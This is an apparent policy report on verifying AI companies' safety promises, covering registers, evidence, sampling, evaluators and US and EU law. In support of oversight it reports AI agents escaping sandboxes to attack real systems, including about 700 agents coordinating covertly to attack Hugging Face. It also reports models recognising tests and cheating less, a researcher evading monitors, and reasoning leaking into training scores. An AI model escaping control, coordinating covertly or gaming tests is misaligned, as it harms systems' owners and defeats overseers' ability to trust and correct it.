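An auditor can see confidential entries and has less reason to flatter the company, although the company pays its fee. The bigger problem is that a new auditor may start a fresh list and lose the old dates, unless the contract requires the previous auditor to hand over its records.

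A regulator can require register entries in a standard form and compare companies. But public bodies are often slow. The FDA's eighteen-month delay in reporting on promised drug studies is longer than many AI models stay in use.

Watchdogs are quick and can criticise anyone. Because they depend on public material, they are good at noticing that a document is missing but poor at judging whether an unpublished safeguard works.

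Existing trackers have different strengths. NTSB's is the best at recording refusals and alternative fixes. The health department's tracker shows whether an agency agreed to each recommendation, but its headline totals are unclear about items closed without action. Anthropic's archive keeps the original wording of the company's goals, which few others do, but Anthropic judges its own results. METR's list of published safety frameworks is useful, although it doesn't track the promises in them. The Midas Project grades whether companies keep their promises, but by its own standard.

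Nobody seems to be responsible for keeping a register for the White House accord. Trump posted the agreement on Truth Social, and the White House posted the December dates on X. Duball reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing the commitments. Posts are a fragile record, and these have no place to list who owns each commitment, how it has changed or what came of it.

The best arrangement is probably for the company to keep the working register and give an outside body a dated copy every month that the company can't alter. For the accord companies, the auditor could hold the copies until a regulator takes over, with a duty to pass them on to any successor. The company would publish the open parts of the register, which watchdogs could archive and compare. The extra cost over keeping a single list is mostly staff time, and copying a file once a month takes little of it.

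### How companies can game the register

The simplest trick is vague wording, since a company can declare a promise to "strengthen" a control finished at any time. The signs in the register are a high share of entries with no acceptance test or due date, and work marked "ongoing" for several quarters. An overseer can also give two reviewers a random sample of entries every few months and record how often they agree on whether the company has kept each promise. If agreement falls, the wording is getting vaguer.

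Doing the easy items first makes the completion rate look good while the dangerous problems wait. The US tax agency's completion rate looked good for a similar reason, because most of the fixes it had finished were cheap. A much higher completion rate for low-risk promises than for high-risk ones is a sign of this problem. The gap can also arise because difficult fixes take longer, so start dates are more informative than finish dates. Difficulty doesn't explain the gap if staff are completing minor repairs while nobody has begun the serious ones.

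Splitting one promise into several improves the rate without any extra work. Suppose a company has five findings and makes one promise for each. It keeps four and is late with one, so 20 per cent are late. If it had divided each of the four easy promises into three, it would have 12 on time and one late:

1 ÷ 13 = 8 per cent

The warning sign would have been the rise in promises per finding, from 1 to 2.6. The remedy is to calculate the rate per finding and count a finding as late if any part of the response is late. A company can also split a promise that is already at risk of being late, deliver the easy part, and enter the rest as new work with a new date. The register then shows a promise made long after the finding it answers, so each part should keep the original due date.

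Quiet edits are changes to a promise's date or wording that are not recorded in the change log. An overseer who has monthly copies of the register can find them by comparing each copy with the previous one. If unusually few promises are overdue while the average age of promises keeps rising, that would be a reason to check for quiet edits.

Outsiders can detect edits even in the confidential part of the register. Each month the company runs the whole register through a standard program that produces a short code, called a hash, and publishes the hash. Changing even one digit of the file later would produce a different hash. An auditor who sees the full register two years later can run the same program and check that the hashes match. Nobody can learn anything useful about the register's contents from the published hash.

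A hash can't reveal a finding that the company never entered. To catch such omissions, the auditor has to start from other records, such as evaluators' reports, incident logs and staff complaints, and check that each problem in them has a number in the register.

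## Checking that a fix was made and works

When a company submits evidence that it has fixed a safety problem, someone has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. For a dangerous problem, the evidence should include an outside test that tries to make the problem happen again, followed by a period of results from ordinary use. METR's reviews of Anthropic, which relied heavily on documents and written answers, show in unusual detail how outside checking works at an AI company.

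### Evidence from weakest to strongest

| Evidence | What the overseer gets | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The company's word | A statement that the fix is done | Nobody outside can test it |
| Documents | A new procedure, design or training record | Staff may not follow the procedure |
| Configuration or log records | The settings on a given day, or a record of what the system did | One fault can switch off both the safeguard and the log |
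| Inspection | A look at the live system and answers from the staff who run it | It covers one day and only what the overseer asks to see |
| Independent retest | An outsider's attempt to make the problem happen again | The test may be too narrow, or the model may recognise it |
| Results over time | The failure rate in ordinary use after the fix | It is slow, and says little about rare failures |

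In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. It later assured members of Congress that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-ins. Casar (2026), a US congressman, replied that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate that claim while the company withheld the logs. Anthropic may well be right, since the models were deliberately running without those safeguards, but Congress had no evidence beyond the company's assurance. If publishing the logs would help attackers, Anthropic could show them to an auditor in confidence.

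A document that describes future work is little better as evidence of a fix. Some US states, for example, accepted nursing homes' correction plans as proof that the homes had fixed their problems.

The ranking isn't strict, because a thorough retest can be more informative than months of use without an incident. Anthropic found the three incidents among 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, another 1,000 runs would have about a 2 per cent chance of producing a break-in, even if nobody had fixed anything. A retest that recreates the original fault could need far fewer runs.

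The evidence an overseer asks for should depend on the risk:

- Low risk: a document or configuration record, with random checks later.
- Medium risk: configuration or log records from every affected system, plus an inspection by someone outside the team that did the work.
- High risk: an independent retest before closure and results over time afterwards, much like the effectiveness checks that medical device makers must do.

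A high-risk item can close provisionally after the retest, but it should close for good only after a set period, such as 90 days of normal use that includes at least one new model.

A company can also make the check a condition of using the system again. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models learn, for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments and required every repaired one to pass a new review before returning to training. The rule is strong because a team that skips the check can't use its environment.

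Anthropic's own staff did the reviewing, and some wrongly dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer. An overseer should therefore check samples of both dismissed warnings and completed fixes.

### Was it done, does it cover everything, did it work?

An overseer needs to ask three separate questions about a fix, because a good answer to one can hide a bad answer to another.

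After the July disclosures, Anthropic reported that it had built a filter that detects when a model tries to break out of a test environment, blocks the attempt and alerts a person. An overseer could check that this was done by reading the deployment records and then staging a harmless escape attempt to see whether the alert arrives.

Checking a fix includes checking that it covers every affected system. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced filters to stop its models helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that until April 2026 these filters didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so even a careful study of the logs would have missed the gap.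 Anthropic could have found it by listing every route to the models and testing the filters on each one.

Claims about testing can have the same problem. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Three days later, the company corrected it to make clear that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system.

A single check may not show whether a fix has lasted. Anthropic reads its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. If the program that scores a model during training can also see this reasoning, the model may learn to hide what it is really doing. Anthropic has tried to keep the reasoning out of the scoring, and more than once it believed it had nearly succeeded before finding new leaks. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's August report, gives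 Anthropic's estimates that the leaks affected 5.1 per cent of training episodes for Mythos Preview, 0.27 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 2.7 per cent for Mythos 5. An overseer who compared only the first two models would have seen a 95 per cent drop and might have marked the problem as fixed.

### Checking a sample of closed items

An overseer who can't check every closed item can check some at random. Suppose that 20 per cent of the closed items aren't really fixed. Each check then has an 80 per cent chance of landing on a good one, so the chance that ten checks find at least one bad closure is:

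1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89, or 89 per cent

Thirteen checks fall just short of 95 per cent, and 14 reach it. If bad closures are rarer, the overseer needs many more.

| Share of closed items not fixed | Chance that ten checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 299 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 20% | 89% | 14 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |

These figures assume a long list. The odds are slightly better on a short one. If eight of 40 closed items are bad, ten checks will find at least one bad item 92 per cent of the time.

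These figures also assume that a check never misses a bad fix. If each check recognises a bad fix only 70 per cent of the time, the chance that ten checks find at least one drops from 89 to 78 per cent, and the overseer needs 20 checks instead of 14.

If the overseer checks ten closed items and finds no bad ones, it can reasonably conclude that most closures are sound, but not that nearly all of them are. Even if 26 per cent of the closed items were bad, it would still have a 5 per cent chance of finding none in ten.

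The overseer should draw the sample from the full list after the items have closed. If the company picks the items, or knows in advance which ones the overseer will pick, it can make sure those are in order. When a check fails, the overseer should reopen the item, find out why it was wrongly closed, and check every other item that could share the cause, such as those signed off by the same reviewer.

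Anthropic combined full checks with sampling to look for misuse during the eleven months without filters. A model read everything the contractors had typed and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

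Reading all 62 was sensible. The random sample is less reassuring, because even if 30 of the 378 transcripts were clean, about 9 per cent of the group, or some 34 transcripts, could still contain undetected misuse. Anthropic also acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors, and that a red-teaming role would have given them the access they needed. Such a person would therefore have been easiest to miss in the transcripts that Anthropic sampled most lightly.

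An overseer should check every fix, not just a sample, when a single bad one could cause severe or irreversible harm, or when the list is so short that sampling saves little work. It should also check every fix when a program can do so with little effort, as with the network settings of test environments. Before the July disclosures, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. According to Casar, Anthropic said the earliest break-in went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify that the environment is sealed before every cybersecurity evaluation.

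### METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low". The worry is that AI able to do research by itself could advance technology faster than people can control it. Anthropic's models had already mastered most of its tests of independent work, so the rating relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Claude Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

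For its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR received from Anthropic the survey questions, details of the company's follow-up with participants, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring the pace of Anthropic's research. METR could also use material from an earlier review, including passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions, and could put further questions to Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. METR began the official review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and sent a draft on 14 April.

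METR objected mainly to the survey, because it couldn't establish that the risk was very low. The lowest-risk answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so someone who put the chance at 1 per cent would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at 45 per cent.

Five of the 16 employees first gave an answer that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question. Because Anthropic followed up only on the worrying answers, the follow-up could make the result look safer but not more dangerous.

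METR asked for a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option for risks below 1 per cent. It also recommended that Anthropic report other signs of faster progress, such as how efficiently its researchers use computing power.

On 27 April METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that took expected corrections into account. The updated version drops two criticisms: that Anthropic had miscounted the unanswered question, and that it had left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements to the model's tools. METR dropped them because it expected Anthropic to correct the text, but it had not seen the corrected report, so the updated review is not evidence that Anthropic made the corrections. METR (2026) handled this honestly by recommending that readers use the original review and promising another update if the published changes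 materially affected its opinions.

The criticisms of the survey itself remained, because changing a few words couldn't repair it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees, though it had no reason to think anyone had put strong pressure on them. It also lacked the expertise to investigate Anthropic's claim that automated AI research would serve as an early warning for other fields, such as biology.

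Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but didn't use it, and it didn't remove any text. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not block a whole review.

METR's review covered only one kind of risk and left out the sections on biological and chemical weapons. In August, after finding the gap in its filters, Anthropic raised its February rating for those weapons from "very low" to "low". METR might not have found the gap even if it had reviewed those sections, since the February report didn't cover the contractor platforms. A reader who knew only that METR had reviewed "the Risk Report" could easily have assumed that it had checked the whole document.

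### When evaluators come back

METR had done something similar a few weeks earlier with Anthropic's report on sabotage, the risk that a model secretly undermines the company's work. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and a revision it received on 3 March, and again expected the public report to change in line with the revision. In both cases METR checked a revised text, which is useful when a company has misdescribed its evidence, but an evaluator that finds a safeguard doesn't work needs to attack it again after the fix.

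Outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026, and OpenAI later reported that it had widened the monitoring's coverage. Repeating the original tests would provide stronger evidence that the gaps were closed than the company's report does.

Anthropic said in August that it planned to work with METR on an independent review of the cybersecurity incidents. Casar asked Anthropic to commit to publishing METR's findings in full and to give a date. An overseer should ask for both when a company announces a review, because the company could otherwise keep an unfavourable review private or leave it unfinished.

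### Why fixes to AI models are hard to verify

AI companies replace their models every few months, so a review can be out of date by the time it comes out. METR's review of the Risk Report covers Opus 4.6 and less capable models. By the time METR published it on 8 May, Anthropic had released its risk assessment of the more capable Mythos Preview, which the review expressly excludes. METR's work was still useful, but it no longer covered Anthropic's most capable model.

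The record closing a safety fix should include which versions of the model and safeguard the overseer tested. The item should be reopened for a retest if either one changes substantially or if the company starts using the model in a new setting.

A fix may also work only on the cases that prompted it. Anthropic wanted to exclude from its training data a set of transcripts of models deceiving their trainers. It relied partly on filtering out files with a marker used to label text that companies shouldn't train on. But people had copied the transcripts to other sites before the marker existed, so the copies didn't have it. A second filter, which looked for similar text, was misconfigured, and nobody noticed for several generations of models. Testing the filters only on the marked files could have missed both problems.

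Safety tests for models can be too narrow in the same way. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its checks before release hadn't warned it of misbehaviour as severe as the break-ins. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model can't solve within the rules. These tests are useful, but a model could learn to pass them and still misbehave in a different situation. The overseer should keep some tests secret from the company and test variations of the original incident, changing details such as the task, the tools and the wording of the instructions.

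Test recognition is the hardest of these problems, because a model that realises it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. In one experiment, Anthropic trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to seek high scores even by cheating. On impossible coding tasks, the trained model cheated significantly less when told it was being tested for cheating. Before this training, telling the model this made no significant difference to how much it cheated.

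Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of real tasks. In the first round of testing it detects none of the tests, so it misbehaves in 2 per cent of them too. By the retest it detects four out of five tests and behaves perfectly in those, so the rate falls to 0.4 per cent. The overseer sees an 80 per cent improvement, although nobody has fixed anything.

Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. In the July incidents, Anthropic had told its models that their environments were simulated, and its early investigation suggests that the models explained away evidence that they were attacking real systems. An overseer can't solve the problem just by making all tests look artificial or all tests look real.

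It helps to run the same task with and without signs that it is a test and compare the results. Anthropic's investigators have similarly been rerunning the incidents with small changes, and are also inspecting the models' internal workings. Records of ordinary use also help, although a model may behave differently if it can tell that someone is monitoring it.

Where possible, companies should also use safeguards that don't depend on the model's behaviour. For example, a network block should keep a model off the internet even if the model detects the test, and an engineer can check the block directly. A capable model may still find a flaw in the block, so Anthropic asks its outside testers to have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment.

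### Who should do the checking

An auditor hired by the company is the easiest option to organise. A contract can require the auditor to cover every system and return each year. The companies in the White House accord have promised to appoint an auditor by the end of December. But a company can replace an auditor it finds too strict, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Letting someone other than the managers choose the auditor would help. According to Anthropic, since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers. The Trust hadn't requested a review of the August report by the time it was published.

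Evaluators who work inside a company can test things that an outsider would struggle to learn from its documents. A METR researcher spent weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. METR (2026) reports that the researcher, posing as a misbehaving model, got past the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

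Embedded evaluators depend on the company for their desks, accounts and permission to return. They may also come to like the people they work with and give them the benefit of the doubt. A fixed term, a guaranteed right to publish and a different evaluator for the retest would reduce these risks, though a new evaluator needs time to learn the systems.

Government testers don't depend on fees from the companies they test, and they can compare several companies and use classified knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute also seems to be very good at testing. Mowshowitz reads the August report as showing that the institute finds new ways around Anthropic's safeguards much better than the company's other methods do. But a government can change its priorities, and an institute without legal powers still needs the company's cooperation.

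Government testing can also go wrong. In August the institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Whoever retests a fix also needs safeguards, and someone else should check them.

For most companies, the auditor is the best choice for routine closures because it can cover the whole register. A high-risk fix to a system that outsiders can't see needs an embedded evaluator, and a fix that involves weapons or serious cyberattacks should go to a government tester where possible. None of them should retest a fix they helped design.

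Any published result should state what the reviewer examined and whether the public version omits anything important. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers can't verify this, but METR would be risking its reputation if it were false.

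## Legal powers to hold AI companies to safety promises

California can fine a large AI company up to $1 million for breaking its own published safety framework. New York and Illinois have similar laws that take effect in January 2027, and the European Commission has had the power to impose much larger fines since August 2026. But when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it relied on older laws against misleading business practices and public nuisances.

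| Power | Promises it reaches | Who can get evidence | Cost of a breach | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The company's published framework | State offices receive reports but can't inspect | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026, but not the basis of the OpenAI suit |
| New York and Illinois laws | Similar frameworks | New York: a new state office. Illinois: an outside auditor from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Not yet in force |
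| EU AI Act | Legal duties to control serious risks, and promises the Commission makes binding | The European Commission | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Powers began in August 2026 |
| OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California | 20 concessions on control and safety | The attorney general | None stated, a court settles disputes | OpenAI's safety committee has formally delayed two releases |
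| California's consumer and nuisance laws | Any misleading public statement, and dangerous conduct | The attorney general, by subpoena | $2,500 per violation, plus court orders | Suit filed in November 2026, undecided |

The White House accord isn't in the table because it carries no penalty.

### What California's SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, sets its strictest rules for companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework.

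The framework must address catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the protection of model weights. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself. It doesn't have to set any dates, so it can comply with the law without making any promise that could be late.

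The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification, so a company can legally weaken a promise as long as it does so publicly.

Here is how the law would probably apply to four invented cases:

| What the company does | Does it break SB 53? |
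|---|---|
| Skips a test that its framework promises | Yes |
| Drops the test from the framework, then publishes the new text and a reason within 30 days | No |
| Misses a date on a separate list of safety goals | Probably not |
| Announces that it met that date, knowing that it didn't | Probably, if the goal concerns catastrophic risk |

The last case falls under a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. The ban covers statements made anywhere, including in blog posts and voluntary policies, but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

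### Evidence and penalties under SB 53

When a large company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. This requirement is relevant to the dispute over the risk tiers missing from OpenAI's recent releases. If OpenAI assigned those tiers privately, the law seems to require it to publish at least a summary of the results.

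Companies must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. They must do this every three months unless they set another "reasonable schedule". The law gives the office no power to demand the full assessment, enter a company's premises or test a model.

Employees may also provide evidence. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, and large companies must give them an anonymous way to report problems internally. A company can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. An investigator should therefore be able to compare the two versions even years later.

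The duty to report incidents is narrow. A company has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but losing control of a model counts only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. State officials said the July attack on Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

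Legislators weakened the bill before it passed. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists changes that made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered, and a far smaller share for the largest.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is. The law doesn't set out how to count violations, so a company that skips a promised test on three models might owe one penalty or three. It also doesn't give the attorney general a specific power to make the company run the tests.

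### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which takes effect on the same day but delays its most demanding parts for a year.

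| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Enforced by | Attorney general | A new office in the financial services department, and the attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
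| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

New York's penalties were originally ten times higher, at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The most useful difference from California may be New York's new office, which can make rules and so adjust to new problems faster than a legislature can. The law firm Davis Polk says the office can also enforce some of the duties itself.

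According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Illinois law is the first of the three to require an independent auditor to check each year whether a large company is complying. This addresses the main weakness in California's law, which relies heavily on what companies choose to report. But if a company's framework is vague, the auditor may have little to test.

Illinois could also, at least on paper, make a company stop offering its frontier models in the state if it misses a filing, which could hurt more than a fine. DLA Piper (2026) quotes a rule that companies may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a fee. That duty begins in January 2027, a year before the audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

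### Can a company comply with a thinner document?

These laws punish a company for breaking its own framework, so the company has a reason to promise less there and make its more ambitious promises elsewhere.

The law enforces Anthropic's compliance framework, not its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. If Model Republic is right that the framework contains no binding safeguards, Anthropic could fail to apply a safeguard described in the policy without violating the framework.

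OpenAI also has two documents, its voluntary Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote for California and the EU. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned over OpenAI's change of corporate structure, compares the two.

| Subject | Voluntary framework | Framework for legal compliance |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a critical level of ability | OpenAI stops further development | No equivalent promise |
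| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Who judges whether safeguards are sufficient | A named internal advisory group | No equivalent promise |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Mostly not covered |

The last row matters a great deal, since the models that attacked Hugging Face were in internal testing.

The coalition also found that OpenAI hadn't kept its voluntary framework current. OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached a critical level of ability, because it didn't yet contain safeguards for that level. By September 2026 OpenAI had rated its Astra model critical for cyberattacks, but the framework still dated from April 2025. OpenAI had said in August that it would update the framework, and it was adding safeguards in the meantime. SB 53 probably can't penalise this kind of delay if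 the promise appears only in the voluntary document.

Defenders of these laws reply that detailed rules would soon be outdated. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours starting with compulsory disclosure for that reason. A list of safety tests written into law in 2024, for example, would probably have missed the danger of hundreds of AI agents cooperating to escape a test.

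*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, similarly argues that companies should design their own safety practices while the government checks their claims. SB 53 gives companies that freedom but does much less to verify what they claim. The report also says that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it hears about serious incidents.

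A law could let companies choose their own safeguards but still require every framework to state what triggers each safeguard, who checks it and by when. It could also require the compliance document to be at least as strict as any other safety policy the company publishes, but some companies would respond by weakening their voluntary policies.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act depends less on what a company chooses to promise, because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

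A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet the duties. Its safety chapter asks companies to write a framework, follow it and report to the European Commission's AI Office on each model. A company that doesn't sign the code has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. Under the AI Act it can:

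- demand documents and information
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model
- require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model
- make a company's promise to reduce a systemic risk legally binding.

The last power, in Article 93, is the closest thing in any of these laws to an enforceable corrective action plan. For example, if the Commission found that a company's filters against biological weapons didn't cover all of its products, the company could offer to extend them by 1 March. The Commission could then make the offer binding and end its inquiry, and it would have a precise promise to enforce if the company missed the date.

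The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, it would be:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access to a model or supplying misleading information. When setting a fine, it must take into account any promises the company made under the code.

By the start of December 2026, the Commission had held these powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how firmly it will use them. A long investigation could also end after the model that prompted it is no longer in use.

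### OpenAI's agreement with California

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under the control of its original nonprofit. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state and could have objected. He agreed not to object in return for promises set out in his office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

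The central safety promise is that the company's directors will consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or stop a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board.

OpenAI also accepted several reporting duties:

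- The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
- Its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and a committee of the nonprofit's board twice a year.
- The nonprofit must give at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain major changes, such as a new mission or a change of control.
- It must also give advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority, but with no minimum period.

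The attorney general can hire experts to review the major changes at the nonprofit's expense. Few overseers have that right, and it removes one common excuse for a weak review.

The 20 concessions vary a lot in how specific they are. One gives OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board, and anyone can check whether it has done so. Another says OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers and others, a promise that almost any activity would satisfy.

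The agreement sets no fines. The San Francisco Superior Court would settle disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The attorney general said he was relying on what OpenAI had told him, which could help the state if any of it proved false.

### What the coalition's review found

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain reviewed the 20 concessions that California and Delaware had obtained. Its verdicts add up as follows:

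| Verdict | Concessions |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain | 1 |
| Too early to say | 2 |

So the coalition could confirm only a quarter of the promises. "Presumed compliant" mostly means the coalition had seen no sign of a breach. For example, there is no public information about how often OpenAI meets the attorney general's office or what they discuss. The attorney general knows whether those meetings took place, so he could fill in much of this table.

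The best evidence of compliance is testimony that the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, gave in a May 2026 trial. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and met no resistance, and that its requests for more information had delayed other releases. This shows that the committee has used its power, although Kolter didn't say which risks it was worried about.

The three "potentially noncompliant" verdicts are weaker than they sound. The first concerns the rule that safety decisions be based only on the mission. OpenAI put this rule into its charter, but the coalition doubts that directors followed it before the Hugging Face attack. The second concerns whether most of the company's directors are independent. The coalition questions this because several run businesses that buy from OpenAI, but only one director is an employee, and the agreement lets the board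 decide who counts as independent. The third concerns resources for the nonprofit, which had no publicly known staff for overseeing the company.

At the time of the review, it was too early to judge two of the promises. OpenAI had not yet appointed a second nonprofit-only director, which it had promised to do by late October, or produced its first annual report. It had added two directors in July, but each joined both boards, so neither was nonprofit-only.

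At the same trial, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, described the nonprofit's role differently. He testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The coalition considers this hard to reconcile with the agreement, but Taylor was answering a question about staff for safety research, so he may not have been describing the board's oversight. OpenAI has also said that the safety committee is overseeing its investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

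The coalition opposed the restructuring and wants stricter oversight, which may bias its judgements. But it separates what it could confirm from what it presumed, and credits OpenAI where the evidence is good.

### The Hugging Face incident

The attack followed two months of warning signs. The coalition's account, based mainly on OpenAI's own reports and press coverage, gives this sequence for 2026:

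| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | AI agents working on separate tasks start to communicate through an improvised message board |
| 27 June | OpenAI staff link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advise that they don't need to stop it |
| 4 July | The agents crash an internal server |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after a repair |
| Soon afterwards | About 700 agents attack Hugging Face |
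| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

These AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) were supposed to be sealed off from the internet and each other. But they ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems.

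Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to their cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI later acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning weren't running on these tests.

The server repair OpenAI made between 4 and 7 July was not tested well enough. It wiped the message board, but the agents found another way to communicate three days later. The coalition's account describes no retest in which an independent team tried to escape before the work resumed.

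### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the nonprofit and the company. No court has yet ruled on the complaint's claims.

| Subject | What the state alleges | What OpenAI has said |
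|---|---|---|
| Safety assurances | OpenAI misled the public by saying that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight | It takes misalignment seriously and has strengthened its safeguards |
| Warning signs | OpenAI ignored or missed evidence that agents had escaped | Its monitors did not run on these tests |
| Other incidents | OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had disclosed only 27 cases | It has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem |
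| Cooperation | OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages | It has engaged constructively with the attorney general |

The figure of 80 comes from the state's account of what OpenAI told it. There is no shared definition of losing control, so the count could include both serious and minor break-ins. But if the two figures count the same kind of incident, the public had heard about only a third of these incidents.

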